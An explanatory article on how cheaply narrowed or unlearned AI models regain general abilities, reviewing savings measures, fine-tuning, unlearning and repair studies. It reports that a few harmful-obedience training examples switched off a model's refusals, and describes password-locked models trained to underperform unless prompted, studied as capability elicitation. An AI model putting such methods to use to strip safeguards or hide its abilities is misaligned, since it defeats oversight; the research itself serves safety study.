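# How cheaply narrowed AI models regain general abilities

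## Narrowing a general model, and what it means for an ability to come back

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A developer who wants a product for one job often starts from such a model and cuts it down, perhaps by training it further on that job alone or by shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware. The result is a narrowed derivative, a model made from a foundation model that its maker intends to do less than the original could. An off-task ability is anything the original could do that lies outside the derivative's purpose.

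Suppose a company takes a general model that handles arithmetic well and trains it further to translate English into Spanish. A customer types "What is 17 times 24?" and gets back "¿Cuánto es 17 por 24?", a correct translation but no answer. There are two possible explanations. The extra training may have destroyed whatever in the model did the multiplying, or it may have left that intact and taught the model to translate everything it receives. In the second case, an engineer might be able to restore the arithmetic within an hour.

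The example is invented, and more extreme than what usually happens. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model from Meta. Its score on a set of grade-school maths problems fell from 83.2 to 75.3 per cent.

### What training changes

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights (eight billion of them in that Llama model), and a fixed procedure for computing with them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and feed the model an enormous body of text. After each batch, an optimization program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a step, and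 the learning rate is the setting that controls its size.

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, on a smaller dataset and usually at a low learning rate. Scholz and colleagues made one pass through a million translation examples in batches of 64, or about 15,600 steps, with a learning rate of one millionth. Each step at that rate changes the weights very little, which is a reason to suspect that much of the original model survives fine-tuning. This is not certain, because thousands of small changes in the same direction add up.

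### Eight ways to narrow a model

Fine-tuning is one method among several, and they differ in how much of the original they leave in place.

- A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of the user's text, changes no weights at all.
- Fine-tuning can shift every weight, most of them slightly.
- An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, which anyone who holds the files can detach again.
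- Pruning deletes weights, or whole neurons, layers or "experts" (sub-networks that specialize in certain inputs).
- Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower numerical precision, for example in 4 bits, so that each value gets rounded to one of a few levels.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, and the student's weights may start out random.
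- Unlearning adjusts the weights until the model behaves as if it lacked certain knowledge. A forget set of texts stands for what it should lose, and a retain set for what it should keep. A common baseline, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), does this by scrambling the model's internal activations on forget-set text.
- Data filtering acts before there are any weights to alter: developers take documents or single tokens on a subject out of the pretraining data.

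Products often combine these methods. The translation models in the Llama experiment, for instance, were fine-tuned with a system prompt that told them to write only the translation. Pruning and quantization differ somewhat from the other methods because developers mostly use them to make a model cheaper to run, and any loss of ability is a side effect.

### Suppressed, removed, never learned

When a model fails to show an off-task ability, that ability may be suppressed, removed, or never learned. A suppressed ability no longer appears in ordinary use but is still largely encoded in the weights. A removed ability is one the model once learned but has lost so completely that regaining it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. A never-learned ability is missing because the model was not trained on the relevant data.

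Researchers have proposed fairly concrete mechanisms for suppression. *Erase or Hide?*, a 2025 paper on unlearning, describes neurons that come to lower the probability of the target answer, while the neurons that carried the knowledge stay as they were. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reaches a similar position through information theory. The last stage of a model, which turns internal states into words, can become insensitive to a fact without changing the amount of information about that fact in the earlier layers.

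"Suppressed" and "removed" are best read as the ends of a scale, and most real derivatives probably fall somewhere between them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a middle level at which the knowledge is weaker than before and partial recovery may still be possible.

### Why a test score cannot settle it

Three models could each score 25 per cent, the result expected from guessing, on a test with four options per question, such as WMDP, a benchmark of hazard-related knowledge that researchers widely use to test unlearning. One model has a suppressed ability, another has had the ability removed, and the third never learned the material. The test can't distinguish them because it records only a model's output under one style of question at one moment, and all three produce guesses.

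Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognizers on German and then switched them abruptly to French. After 4,000 steps of French, their accuracy on German was 25.9 per cent, against 25.4 per cent with shuffled inputs instead of the proper audio, so by this test the models had lost their German. Yet when trained on German again, they reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had previously trained only on French.

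The obvious remedy is to retrain the model briefly and test it again, which is known as relearning in work on unlearning. But relearning alone has the opposite fault, because retraining can also teach the model something new. If the translation tool answers arithmetic questions after a day of arithmetic training, the training may have uncovered an old ability or created a new one, and the final score is the same either way. The test therefore needs a control, which is a comparable model that was trained without the data for the ability and then gets the same retraining. If the tool reaches the same score much sooner than the control, some of the old ability was left over.

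Choosing a comparable model takes some care. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium" and gave copies of one small model three different histories. The first copy learned the fact. The second saw Myrorak and zoridium only in separate sentences that never linked them. The third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on unrelated facts until the first had partly forgotten the original one. The first copy relearned the fact faster than the second, while the third showed no such advantage. This suggests that the first copy's advantage came from the fact itself and not from familiarity with the names or practice at that kind of question. Plantinga and colleagues similarly worried that any early second language might help with German, so they added a control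 that started on English before switching to French. The German-first models still needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps.

A higher score alone also doesn't show that an ability has come back. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies a small network trained to stop reporting one feature of its input, requires a recovered detector to tell inputs with the feature from inputs without it. A translation tool that replied "408" to every question would get 17 times 24 right without having regained the ability to multiply. The test after retraining therefore needs questions that did not appear in the retraining data.

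### Measuring what is left

Psychologists have long had a measure for this. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, published in 1885, studied how ideas fade when left to themselves, and he found that people reacquire apparently forgotten material faster than they first learned it. The difference is called savings. Some studies compare a learner with its own first attempt, but that will not do for a foundation model, which picked up its arithmetic somewhere in the middle of pretraining, mixed in with everything else, at a cost nobody can isolate. The comparison here is with a control model instead:

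savings = 1 − (cost to regain the ability ÷ cost for a control model to learn it)

Suppose the translation tool regains its old arithmetic score after 50 steps of fine-tuning, while a control model needs 2,000 steps to reach that score. Savings are then 1 − 50/2,000, or 0.975, and the ability counts as suppressed. If the tool needed 1,900 steps, savings would be 0.05 and the ability would count as removed. If it needed 2,200, savings would be −0.1, meaning that the tool's training history slowed its relearning. A similar result appears in *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, where the unlearned models resisted relearning more than the control did on one image dataset and less on another.

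We cannot tell from near-zero savings whether an ability was removed or never learned, because by definition both take about the same amount of training to install. Only the model's training history can distinguish the two cases.

A model can also regain an ability in few steps when savings are low. Suppose the tool still relearns arithmetic in 50 steps, but the control learns it in 60. Savings drop to 0.17, and by that measure little of the ability was left, yet anyone can still restore it in 50 steps. This happens when an ability is easy to teach to any competent model. Zhou reports that prior learning saved about 18 per cent of the updates needed to teach a brand-new fact, which was less than one update because a new fact took fewer than four. Savings help show whether the ability was still in the model, but someone worried about misuse will care at least as much about the number of steps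 needed to restore it.

The number also depends on the target level and the retraining recipe the experimenter chooses. In Zhou's experiment the head start was largest after about two updates and had nearly vanished by the sixteenth, when all the copies were close to fully retrained, so a comparison made only at that point would have shown almost no head start. Zhou also says outright that the 18 per cent depends on the recipe as much as on the model. Earlier work on unlearning fixed the target level. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a "relearn time", the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy, and a later variant, the Anamnesis Index, which accepts any accuracy within a set margin of the original.

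A proper control is also expensive, because it means training a second model from scratch without the data in question. For the largest image dataset in *UNO*, the cost ruled this out, and no one is likely to train another Llama without arithmetic just to run the comparison. Researchers often have to use a stand-in, such as a smaller model or a batch of facts the model was never trained on, and a poor stand-in makes the savings figure unreliable.

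### What the cost consists of

In the formula, reactivation cost is the compute, data, skill and access needed to bring an ability back to a stated level.

Compute is the easiest to count. It grows with the number of steps, the size of the model and the size of each batch. Scholz and colleagues report that standard fine-tuning of their eight-billion-weight model took about 17 hours on average on four A100 graphics processors. At that pace, the 50 hypothetical steps above would take a little over three minutes.

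Data means both the number of examples and how hard they are to get. Anyone can generate millions of arithmetic problems, but good training text on a dangerous laboratory technique may be scarce or secret. Savings in data can also differ from savings in compute. If the tool spent its 50 steps on the same 10 problems, and the control needed 100,000 different ones, the savings would be 0.975 in compute and 0.9999 in data (these figures are also invented).

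Skill is hard to measure. Running a published fine-tuning script takes little of it, but working out why a recovery has stalled and which setting to change takes much more. Because skill varies, the cost one team measures is only an upper bound on the lowest cost of recovery, and a more skilled team may soon find a cheaper method.

Access is what a person is able to do to the model. A customer may have only a text box. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through their own servers, and with open weights, which anyone can download and change, every method is available. The same derivative can therefore have very different reactivation costs for different people. If a company narrowed its tool with only a system prompt, an employee can undo that by deleting a paragraph, while a customer has to find wording that gets around it. The savings formula includes compute and data but not skill or access,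 so any claim about reactivation cost has to include those two separately.

### The picture of AI as services

Much of the interest in how easily narrowed models regain general abilities goes back to an argument about what form advanced AI would take. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task, rather than one all-purpose agent. Developing new services would itself be one of these services. His leading example was translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. He thought a first-rate translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but that this breadth was harmless in itself because training for the task would focus the system on translating.

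Drexler mentions two ways to limit a system's competence: restricting its knowledge, which resembles today's data filtering, and training it with a tight focus on the task, which resembles fine-tuning. But the translators he had in mind were Google's systems of the time, which engineers trained as translators on tens of millions of sentence pairs. His report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. A present-day translation service is often a general model with some extra training, like the Llama derivatives above, and it has off-task abilities that Google's systems never had. Drexler also distinguished sharply between the capacity to learn and actual competence. A suppressed ability is hard to place in either category, because the model has already done the learning but lacks the competence until someone pays to restore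 it. Whether such a derivative still counts as one of his bounded services is disputed, and the answer depends in good part on how much it costs to restore the ability.

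## Models specialized by fine-tuning

Llama scored eight points lower in grade-school maths after translation training, perhaps because it had lost some of its arithmetic, or only because it had become less likely to use it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) concluded in their influential paper *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning rarely deletes an ability and usually adds something small that hides it. They worked with small models because nobody knows exactly which abilities a full-size language model has or which texts taught it each one.

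### Small models with known abilities

For the most controlled experiments, they used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their program counted how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. Because the model was compiled rather than trained, they knew exactly what its weights computed. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter "b".

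Jain and colleagues produced their other models by ordinary training. They trained some on strings generated by the rules of a formal grammar. Each string came with tokens naming a task, such as counting a given letter. After pretraining these models on several counting and indexing tasks, they fine-tuned them to count only the letter "b". The most realistic models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and could write a story with a requested feature, such as a bad ending or a twist. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists.

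In the counting experiments, Jain and colleagues deliberately made "b" occur exactly once more often than "a" in a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings. On those strings, a model that could already count "a" could get the number of "b"s by adding one. They also varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved "b", from 0.1 to 30 per cent. With 30 per cent, the model could already count "b" before fine-tuning, and they call such an ability strongly relevant to the fine-tuning task. With 0.1 per cent, its most useful ability was counting "a", which gives right answers only when "b" occurs exactly once more often. They call that ability weakly relevant.

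"Add one" is an example of a wrapper, a small change that a model learns on top of an intact ability. If the model has learned only a wrapper, it should still be doing the old counting, and removing the wrapper should expose it. To test this, researchers took grammar models with a weakly relevant ability and deleted the neurons whose removal most improved counting "a". When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, 5 to 15 deletions were enough to restore the old task, and the model got worse at counting "b". Deleting so few neurons can teach a model very little, so the ability to count "a" had almost certainly survived the fine-tuning.

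Two other checks supported the same conclusion. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information out of a model's internal states, could usually still recover the number of "a"s after fine-tuning. The compiled model also usually still attended to the "a"s in a string when the task was to count "b"s.

### Training in reverse

Deleting the right neurons takes skill and full access to the weights. Jain and colleagues also tried a much simpler method they call reverse fine-tuning, in which they trained the fine-tuned model again on data from the original pretraining task. Their baseline was a model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining and then had to learn to count "a". The baseline already knew how to count, so any head start the reverse fine-tuned model had over it must have come from earlier practice with "a" in particular.

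The baseline needed about 4,500 iterations (training steps) to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the larger of the two learning rates. Reverse fine-tuning took between 100 and 1,000 iterations when the model's ability was strongly relevant to the fine-tuning task, and about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. The savings formula gives between 0.78 and 0.98 for the strongly relevant case, but only about 0.33 for the weakly relevant one.

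In the weak case, retraining the ability took two-thirds as long as learning it, even though deleting a dozen neurons could expose it. So a modest saving in a retraining test doesn't mean that little of the ability was left. Retraining can be an inefficient way to remove a wrapper hiding the ability.

The story models are closer to a real product. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to suppress plot twists, using three recipes at two learning rates each, then retrained them to write twists. The control was a model pretrained on data without twists. The researchers used a classifier built on GPT-3.5 to estimate the percentage of stories with a twist.

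| Model before retraining | 0 iterations | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomization, higher rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and "mix and match", higher rate | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Filtering and randomization, lower rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Filtering and "mix and match", lower rate | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
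| Control that never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote plenty of twists before retraining, so they had little to recover. The two randomization models can be compared fairly with the control because all three started at 12 per cent. After 300 iterations, the randomization models had reached 69 and 81 per cent, against 44 per cent for the control. After 3,000, the gap had closed. To reach 56 per cent, the higher-rate model needed at most 30 iterations and the control needed more than 300, so savings were at least 0.9.

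The individual figures are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each was probably computed from a small batch of stories, which would explain jumps such as 88 to 50 to 75. The loss, the prediction error that training reduces, gives steadier evidence. In the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level the baselines never reached.

### From counting letters to recalling facts

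Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether factual knowledge also survives further training. Such knowledge is less self-contained than the ability to count "a"s. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about those 100,000 people, and afterwards about 20,000 new people.

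Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 steps of training on the new people. To see whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for a single pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Because the facts were invented, training on one half could not teach the model the answers to the other. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100 per cent for the model taken at step 150, and to 96 per cent for the model taken at the end of training on the new people. They call this spurious forgetting, a fall in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They think the model loses "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

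They also reproduced a known weakness in a full-size model. Llama 2 7B Chat at first refused every request in a test of harmful prompts. Training it on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent, repeated ten times, cut its safety score to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, also repeated ten times, brought the score back to about 99 per cent. This shows that very little training can switch refusal off and on again. It is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, since ten clear examples might teach refusal to a capable model that had never been trained to refuse, whereas the test with invented biographies rules out that kind of explanation.

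Zheng and colleagues traced the early collapse largely to the layers nearest the input. Freezing these layers raised accuracy on the old questions, measured after all the new training, from 11 to about 40 per cent. Mixing in 20 per cent of the old data raised it to 77 per cent. They theorize that the knowledge survives because the early updates push internal states at right angles to the directions that matter most. But they prove this only for a stack of linear layers with small weights and small changes, which is very different from a working transformer.

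### Why hidden facts can return

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which a model recovered forgotten facts without retraining on them. They pretrained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of the possible answers. For example, A's people came from one set of cities and B's from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A declined slowly without the collapse and recovery.

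To explain this they built a minimal memory, which looks up each fact by a key made of two parts:

key = √α × (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) × (part unique to this fact)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. When the model trains on a new fact, the update also moves the internal state of every fact with a similar key. The unique parts hardly overlap, so to a good approximation each old fact moves like this:

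rate of change of an old fact's internal state ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old facts shift together in the direction that favours the new answers. The model then favours B's half of the vocabulary over A's facts, but those facts keep their positions relative to one another, and the information that distinguishes them is preserved.

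The return of A's facts depends on normalization, a step that rescales every internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a growing shared shift shrinks the part of the state specific to each fact. This helps early on, when the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with the right answers, so training reverses it and A's facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and do lasting damage.

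Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the shared part of the change from the transformer, which then recalled A's facts almost perfectly, apart from the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and tracked its recall of real facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned companies, cities and languages, recall of the old facts dropped sharply, recovered and then gradually declined. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. Palit and colleagues attributed this to the shared shift staying useful, since the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer.

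They then compared OLMo's weights before and after fine-tuning, and removed the single strongest pattern from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random pattern of the same size did nothing. The edit adds no data about the old facts and leaves most of the fine-tuning in place, so it is good evidence that the facts were still in the model. It is less interesting as a recovery method because it needs the original weights, which already contain the facts.

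*Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows another way a model can recover forgotten material without retraining on it. The team trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten steps per article, and repeated the sequence five times. In the second round, the one-billion-weight model's loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that round. This didn't happen when the order was shuffled, and the effect was much weaker in the smallest model. The paper's early evidence suggests that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles similarly, so training on the last few in the cycle also helps with the first. Ordinary specialization doesn't repeat a cycle, so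 a company's translation tool can't be expected to regain its arithmetic this way.

### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim more generally that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, which they call elasticity. They focus mainly on safety training, but the argument would apply to any model trained on a large dataset and then on a small one.

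1. Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower training loss means a shorter file.
2. Ji and colleagues picture a dataset as a branching tree of tokens, with a probability on each branch. A model of limited size captures the tree only down to some depth, and a larger model reaches deeper.
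3. They treat pretraining, specialization and any later fine-tuning as one joint job of compressing three datasets, D₁, D₂ and D₃. In the combined tree, each probability is an average over the three datasets, weighted by their sizes.
4. D₁ is far larger than D₂, and D₃ is far smaller. Write k for |D₁|/|D₂|, a very large number, and l for |D₃|/|D₂|, a very small one.
5. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the normalized compression rates for D₁ and D₂, which measure how well the model fits each. The theorem gives the effect of a little more D₃ on both:

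dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Suppose that pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and specialization 100 million (invented figures). Then k is 100,000, and a small disturbance changes the fit to the specialization data something like 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weakest spring furthest:

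F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(model ‖ Dᵢ)

F corresponds to the force and the dataset's size to the stiffness. ΔD_KL is the change in the gap between the model's distribution and the dataset's.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent, that tokens are binary, and that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation, but step 3 seems to have a more serious one because it treats the model as if it had trained on all the data at once. Real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses only the new data. If the model really behaved as step 3 assumes, specializing it on 100 million tokens after pretraining on 10 trillion would hardly have changed it.

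The theorem also has a problem with its signs. Each dataset's probabilities add up to one, and under Ji and colleagues' definitions this forces the changes in the two rates to cancel when weighted by dataset size: for very small l, k · dγ₁/dl + dγ₂/dl = 0. If one rate rises, the other has to fall, but the theorem has both rising as l grows, which Ji and colleagues read as both fits getting worse. With the signs corrected, one rate still changes k times as fast as the other, so the theorem supports the claim that the small dataset's fit moves much further, but it doesn't establish that this fit gets worse.

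The remaining evidence for the claim is experimental. In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and earlier ones to imitate later ones. Training later snapshots to imitate earlier ones produced the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. This may be only because a less specialized model writes text that is easier to imitate.

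In another set of tests, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The more positive training a model had received, the faster its positivity fell under negative training, before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, and it also appeared when they trained on negative reviews first. The pattern is robust, but it concerns the tone of a model's writing, and the retraining data pushed directly towards the opposite tone. It shows that recent, small-scale training is easy to overwrite, which is a problem for anyone who relies on fine-tuning to keep a model narrow. These tests did not measure whether a skill left out of the retraining, such as arithmetic, also comes back.

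### Skills lost and regained in specialized models

Recent work on ordinary specialization has found larger losses than the Llama translation experiment did. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general-ability scores fell by 33.2 percentage points on average, with losses in abilities including instruction-following and multilingual understanding. The effects can also be very uneven. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested every result on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 comparisons, 55 improved by at least three points, 41 stayed about the same and 30 got worse. In one of the 30, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after training on medical questions.

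Abro and Tahir repaired such models without any training. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split each matrix of differences into patterns ordered by strength (its singular value decomposition). They kept the few strongest patterns and discarded the rest, which they regard as noise left over from training. In one matrix of a Llama model, they kept 30 of 3,072 patterns. The repair took three minutes or less on one graphics processor. On average it undid 81 per cent of the damage and kept 97 per cent of the models' scores on the tasks they had specialized in. For the maths collapse, the only fall of more than 40 points, they report undoing 88 per cent of the damage, which works out at a score of about 82.

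The repair doesn't quite show that the specialized Qwen could still do maths. The repaired model consists of the original weights plus a filtered version of the change from fine-tuning, so the maths may have come back with the original weights. A plain weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models reversed slightly more of the collapse in maths, 92 per cent. The experiment does show that the same weights can hold both medical training and maths ability, so the model could have specialized without losing its maths.

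In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the specialized weights unchanged and attached a small side network, about 0.13 per cent of the model's size, that corrects the model's final internal state before it produces each word. They trained a gate to switch the correction on for general questions and off for the specialty. They trained one side network for each of nine specialized models, using labelled general examples, and then used these networks to train a generator that produces a side network for a new model in one pass. The generator's only input is the difference between the new model's internal states and the original model's on 150 general prompts. The table gives scores for the original, specialized and repaired models on competition maths (MATH) and on two sets of short programming problems.

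| Model and specialty | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, contract clauses | 39.3 → 3.6 → 39.4 | 56.1 → 22.0 → 34.8 | 63.8 → 28.8 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, voice commands | 39.3 → 0.0 → 35.8 | 56.1 → 1.8 → 36.0 | 63.8 → 0.0 → 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, contract clauses | 19.9 → 0.0 → 10.8 | 36.6 → 0.0 → 14.6 | 47.6 → 0.0 → 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, voice commands | 19.9 → 0.0 → 9.4 | 36.6 → 12.2 → 20.7 | 47.6 → 1.2 → 16.8 |

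Qwen regained almost all of its maths ability but only part of its programming ability, and on most of these tests Llama regained about half of its original score or less. Tang and colleagues' headline figure, 93.4 per cent of the original average, is higher because it also covers 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the specialized models had lost less. The repair sometimes raised scores on these benchmarks above the original model's. On one, the contract-clause version of Qwen scored 65.4 after repair, compared with 51.4 for the original model, so the side network added ability as well as restoring it. But a network of about ten million weights is unlikely to have learned competition maths by itself, and most of that recovery probably drew on skill that the larger model still had.

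The pattern of losses supports this reading. A model fine-tuned only to reply with a short label may well stop writing out solutions or programs, and then it scores zero on any test that needs them, whatever it knows. The same models often lost only a few points on multiple-choice questions. This is close to the wrapper idea, although Tang and colleagues didn't look for a wrapper.

These repairs give little evidence of how hard it would be for someone who has only the specialized weights to recover the general skills. All of the specialized models in the HyperRepair experiments used adapters, so anyone holding the files could have recovered the maths ability at once by detaching the adapters. Abro and Tahir's method also needs the original checkpoint. These methods are for an owner who wants the specialty and the general skills in one model.

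### When the loss lasts

Jain and colleagues' results depended heavily on the learning rate. They fine-tuned at a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the clearest wrappers appeared at the smaller rate. At the larger rate, the linear probe was less able to recover the old count from models with a weakly relevant ability. The compiled model's attention moved away from the "a"s only when it was fine-tuned at the larger rate on data with no trap. This makes sense because a small rate favours the nearest change that solves the new task, usually a small adjustment to something the model already does, while a larger rate can rebuild the computation.

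The same dependence on learning rate may explain part of the difference between studies of real models. Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned for translation at a learning rate of one millionth, and scores on grade-school maths fell by eight points. Abro and Tahir used a peak rate ten times higher, and in their worst case scores on a similar test fell by 92 points, though the models and tasks differed too. Palit and colleagues found that a higher rate makes models forget more old facts, but that some of this extra forgetting is reversible. A large drop at a high learning rate therefore doesn't prove that an ability has been removed either.

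In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the best reason to think that some forgetting is real overwriting. By the estimates they cite, a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits per weight. They pretrained a model of six million weights on 100 billion tokens, which nearly filled it, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A similar model with less pretraining, and so more room, could learn Spanish without getting worse at English when they also penalized changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the number of training steps grew in inverse proportion, and below a certain rate there was no further benefit.

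This result and elasticity can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Ji and colleagues found that more pretraining data makes a model revert faster after fine-tuning, while Marek and colleagues found that it makes a model of fixed size forget more. The first study measured how quickly a model loses a recently trained behavior, and the second measured how much old knowledge it loses to make room for new material. The second result matters most for narrowed models that are small and heavily trained. Marek and colleagues note that developers use up to 60,000 tokens per weight to train some models meant to be cheap to run, whereas 7 to 20 tokens per weight make the best use of training compute.

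The toy experiments didn't address how much room a model has or how entangled its abilities are. A researcher can locate and switch off counting "a"s separately from counting "b"s. But solving a word problem draws on reading, planning, arithmetic and writing out the steps, and fine-tuning might hide one of these while damaging another. Jain and colleagues describe their definition of a capability as idealized, and don't expect every ability of a large model to fit it. The twist models had a control that never saw a twist, but none of the repair studies had a matching control. Marek and colleagues also didn't test how fast their full model would relearn the English it lost, so we don't know how much of that loss was permanent.

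## Recovery through the prompt alone

Every recovery method described so far changed the weights or attached something to the model. A customer who can only type prompts can still reword the question, which takes a few minutes and requires no training.

A prompt can draw out an ability that the weights hold, or supply one that they lack. Suppose a customer of the translation tool types five solved sums ahead of "What is 17 times 24?" and gets "408". The sums don't contain the answer and are too few to teach multiplication, so the tool could already multiply. If the customer pastes in a large multiplication table instead, a correct answer shows only that the tool can look things up. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes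 it perform well, and they don't count a prompt as reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't.

Researchers have fine-tuned models to solve coding and maths problems well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, these models look weak. Ordinary narrowed models have no password, so researchers have to look for a prompt that brings out their hidden abilities.

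### Prompts after fine-tuning

General models can pick up many tasks from a few worked examples in the prompt, but such examples can fail badly on a fine-tuned model. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, trained mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and reply "True" or "False". They then gave it trivia questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90 per cent of its replies were "True" or "False". When the example showed a translation from English to German, the share passed 99 per cent after 500 steps.

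To find out what the model was learning so early, the researchers shuffled the labels, which kept the format of the answers but broke their connection to the questions. At the start, training on shuffled labels pushed the weights in almost the same direction as training on the true ones (a cosine similarity near 1), but by step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. So the model had learned the format of the answers first. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on maths problems with numerical answers still wrote coherent reasoning about multiple-choice questions, but then failed to choose an option.

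*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) tested whether a fixed correction to a narrowed model's output could undo the damage, as it should if the model had only become biased towards certain words. The correction gave each token a bonus or penalty and adjusted the temperature, a setting that spreads or sharpens the probabilities. Across 14 pairs of original and further-trained models, it recovered at most 36 per cent of the lost ability to predict web text, and almost none in models with extra training on maths. It also recovered 29 per cent in a simulation with purely random damage, so even the better results are weak evidence that the abilities were suppressed rather than destroyed.

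A fine-tuned model may still understand material that it no longer produces. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on strings from an invented grammar, in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of those expansions. The models soon almost stopped writing the other half. But when one of those missing expansions appeared in the prompt, the models still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next nearly as well as possible. This ability took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps to decay.

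The two losses depend differently on the learning rate, η:

steps until the model stops producing a pattern ∝ 1/η

steps until the model stops understanding it ∝ 1/η²

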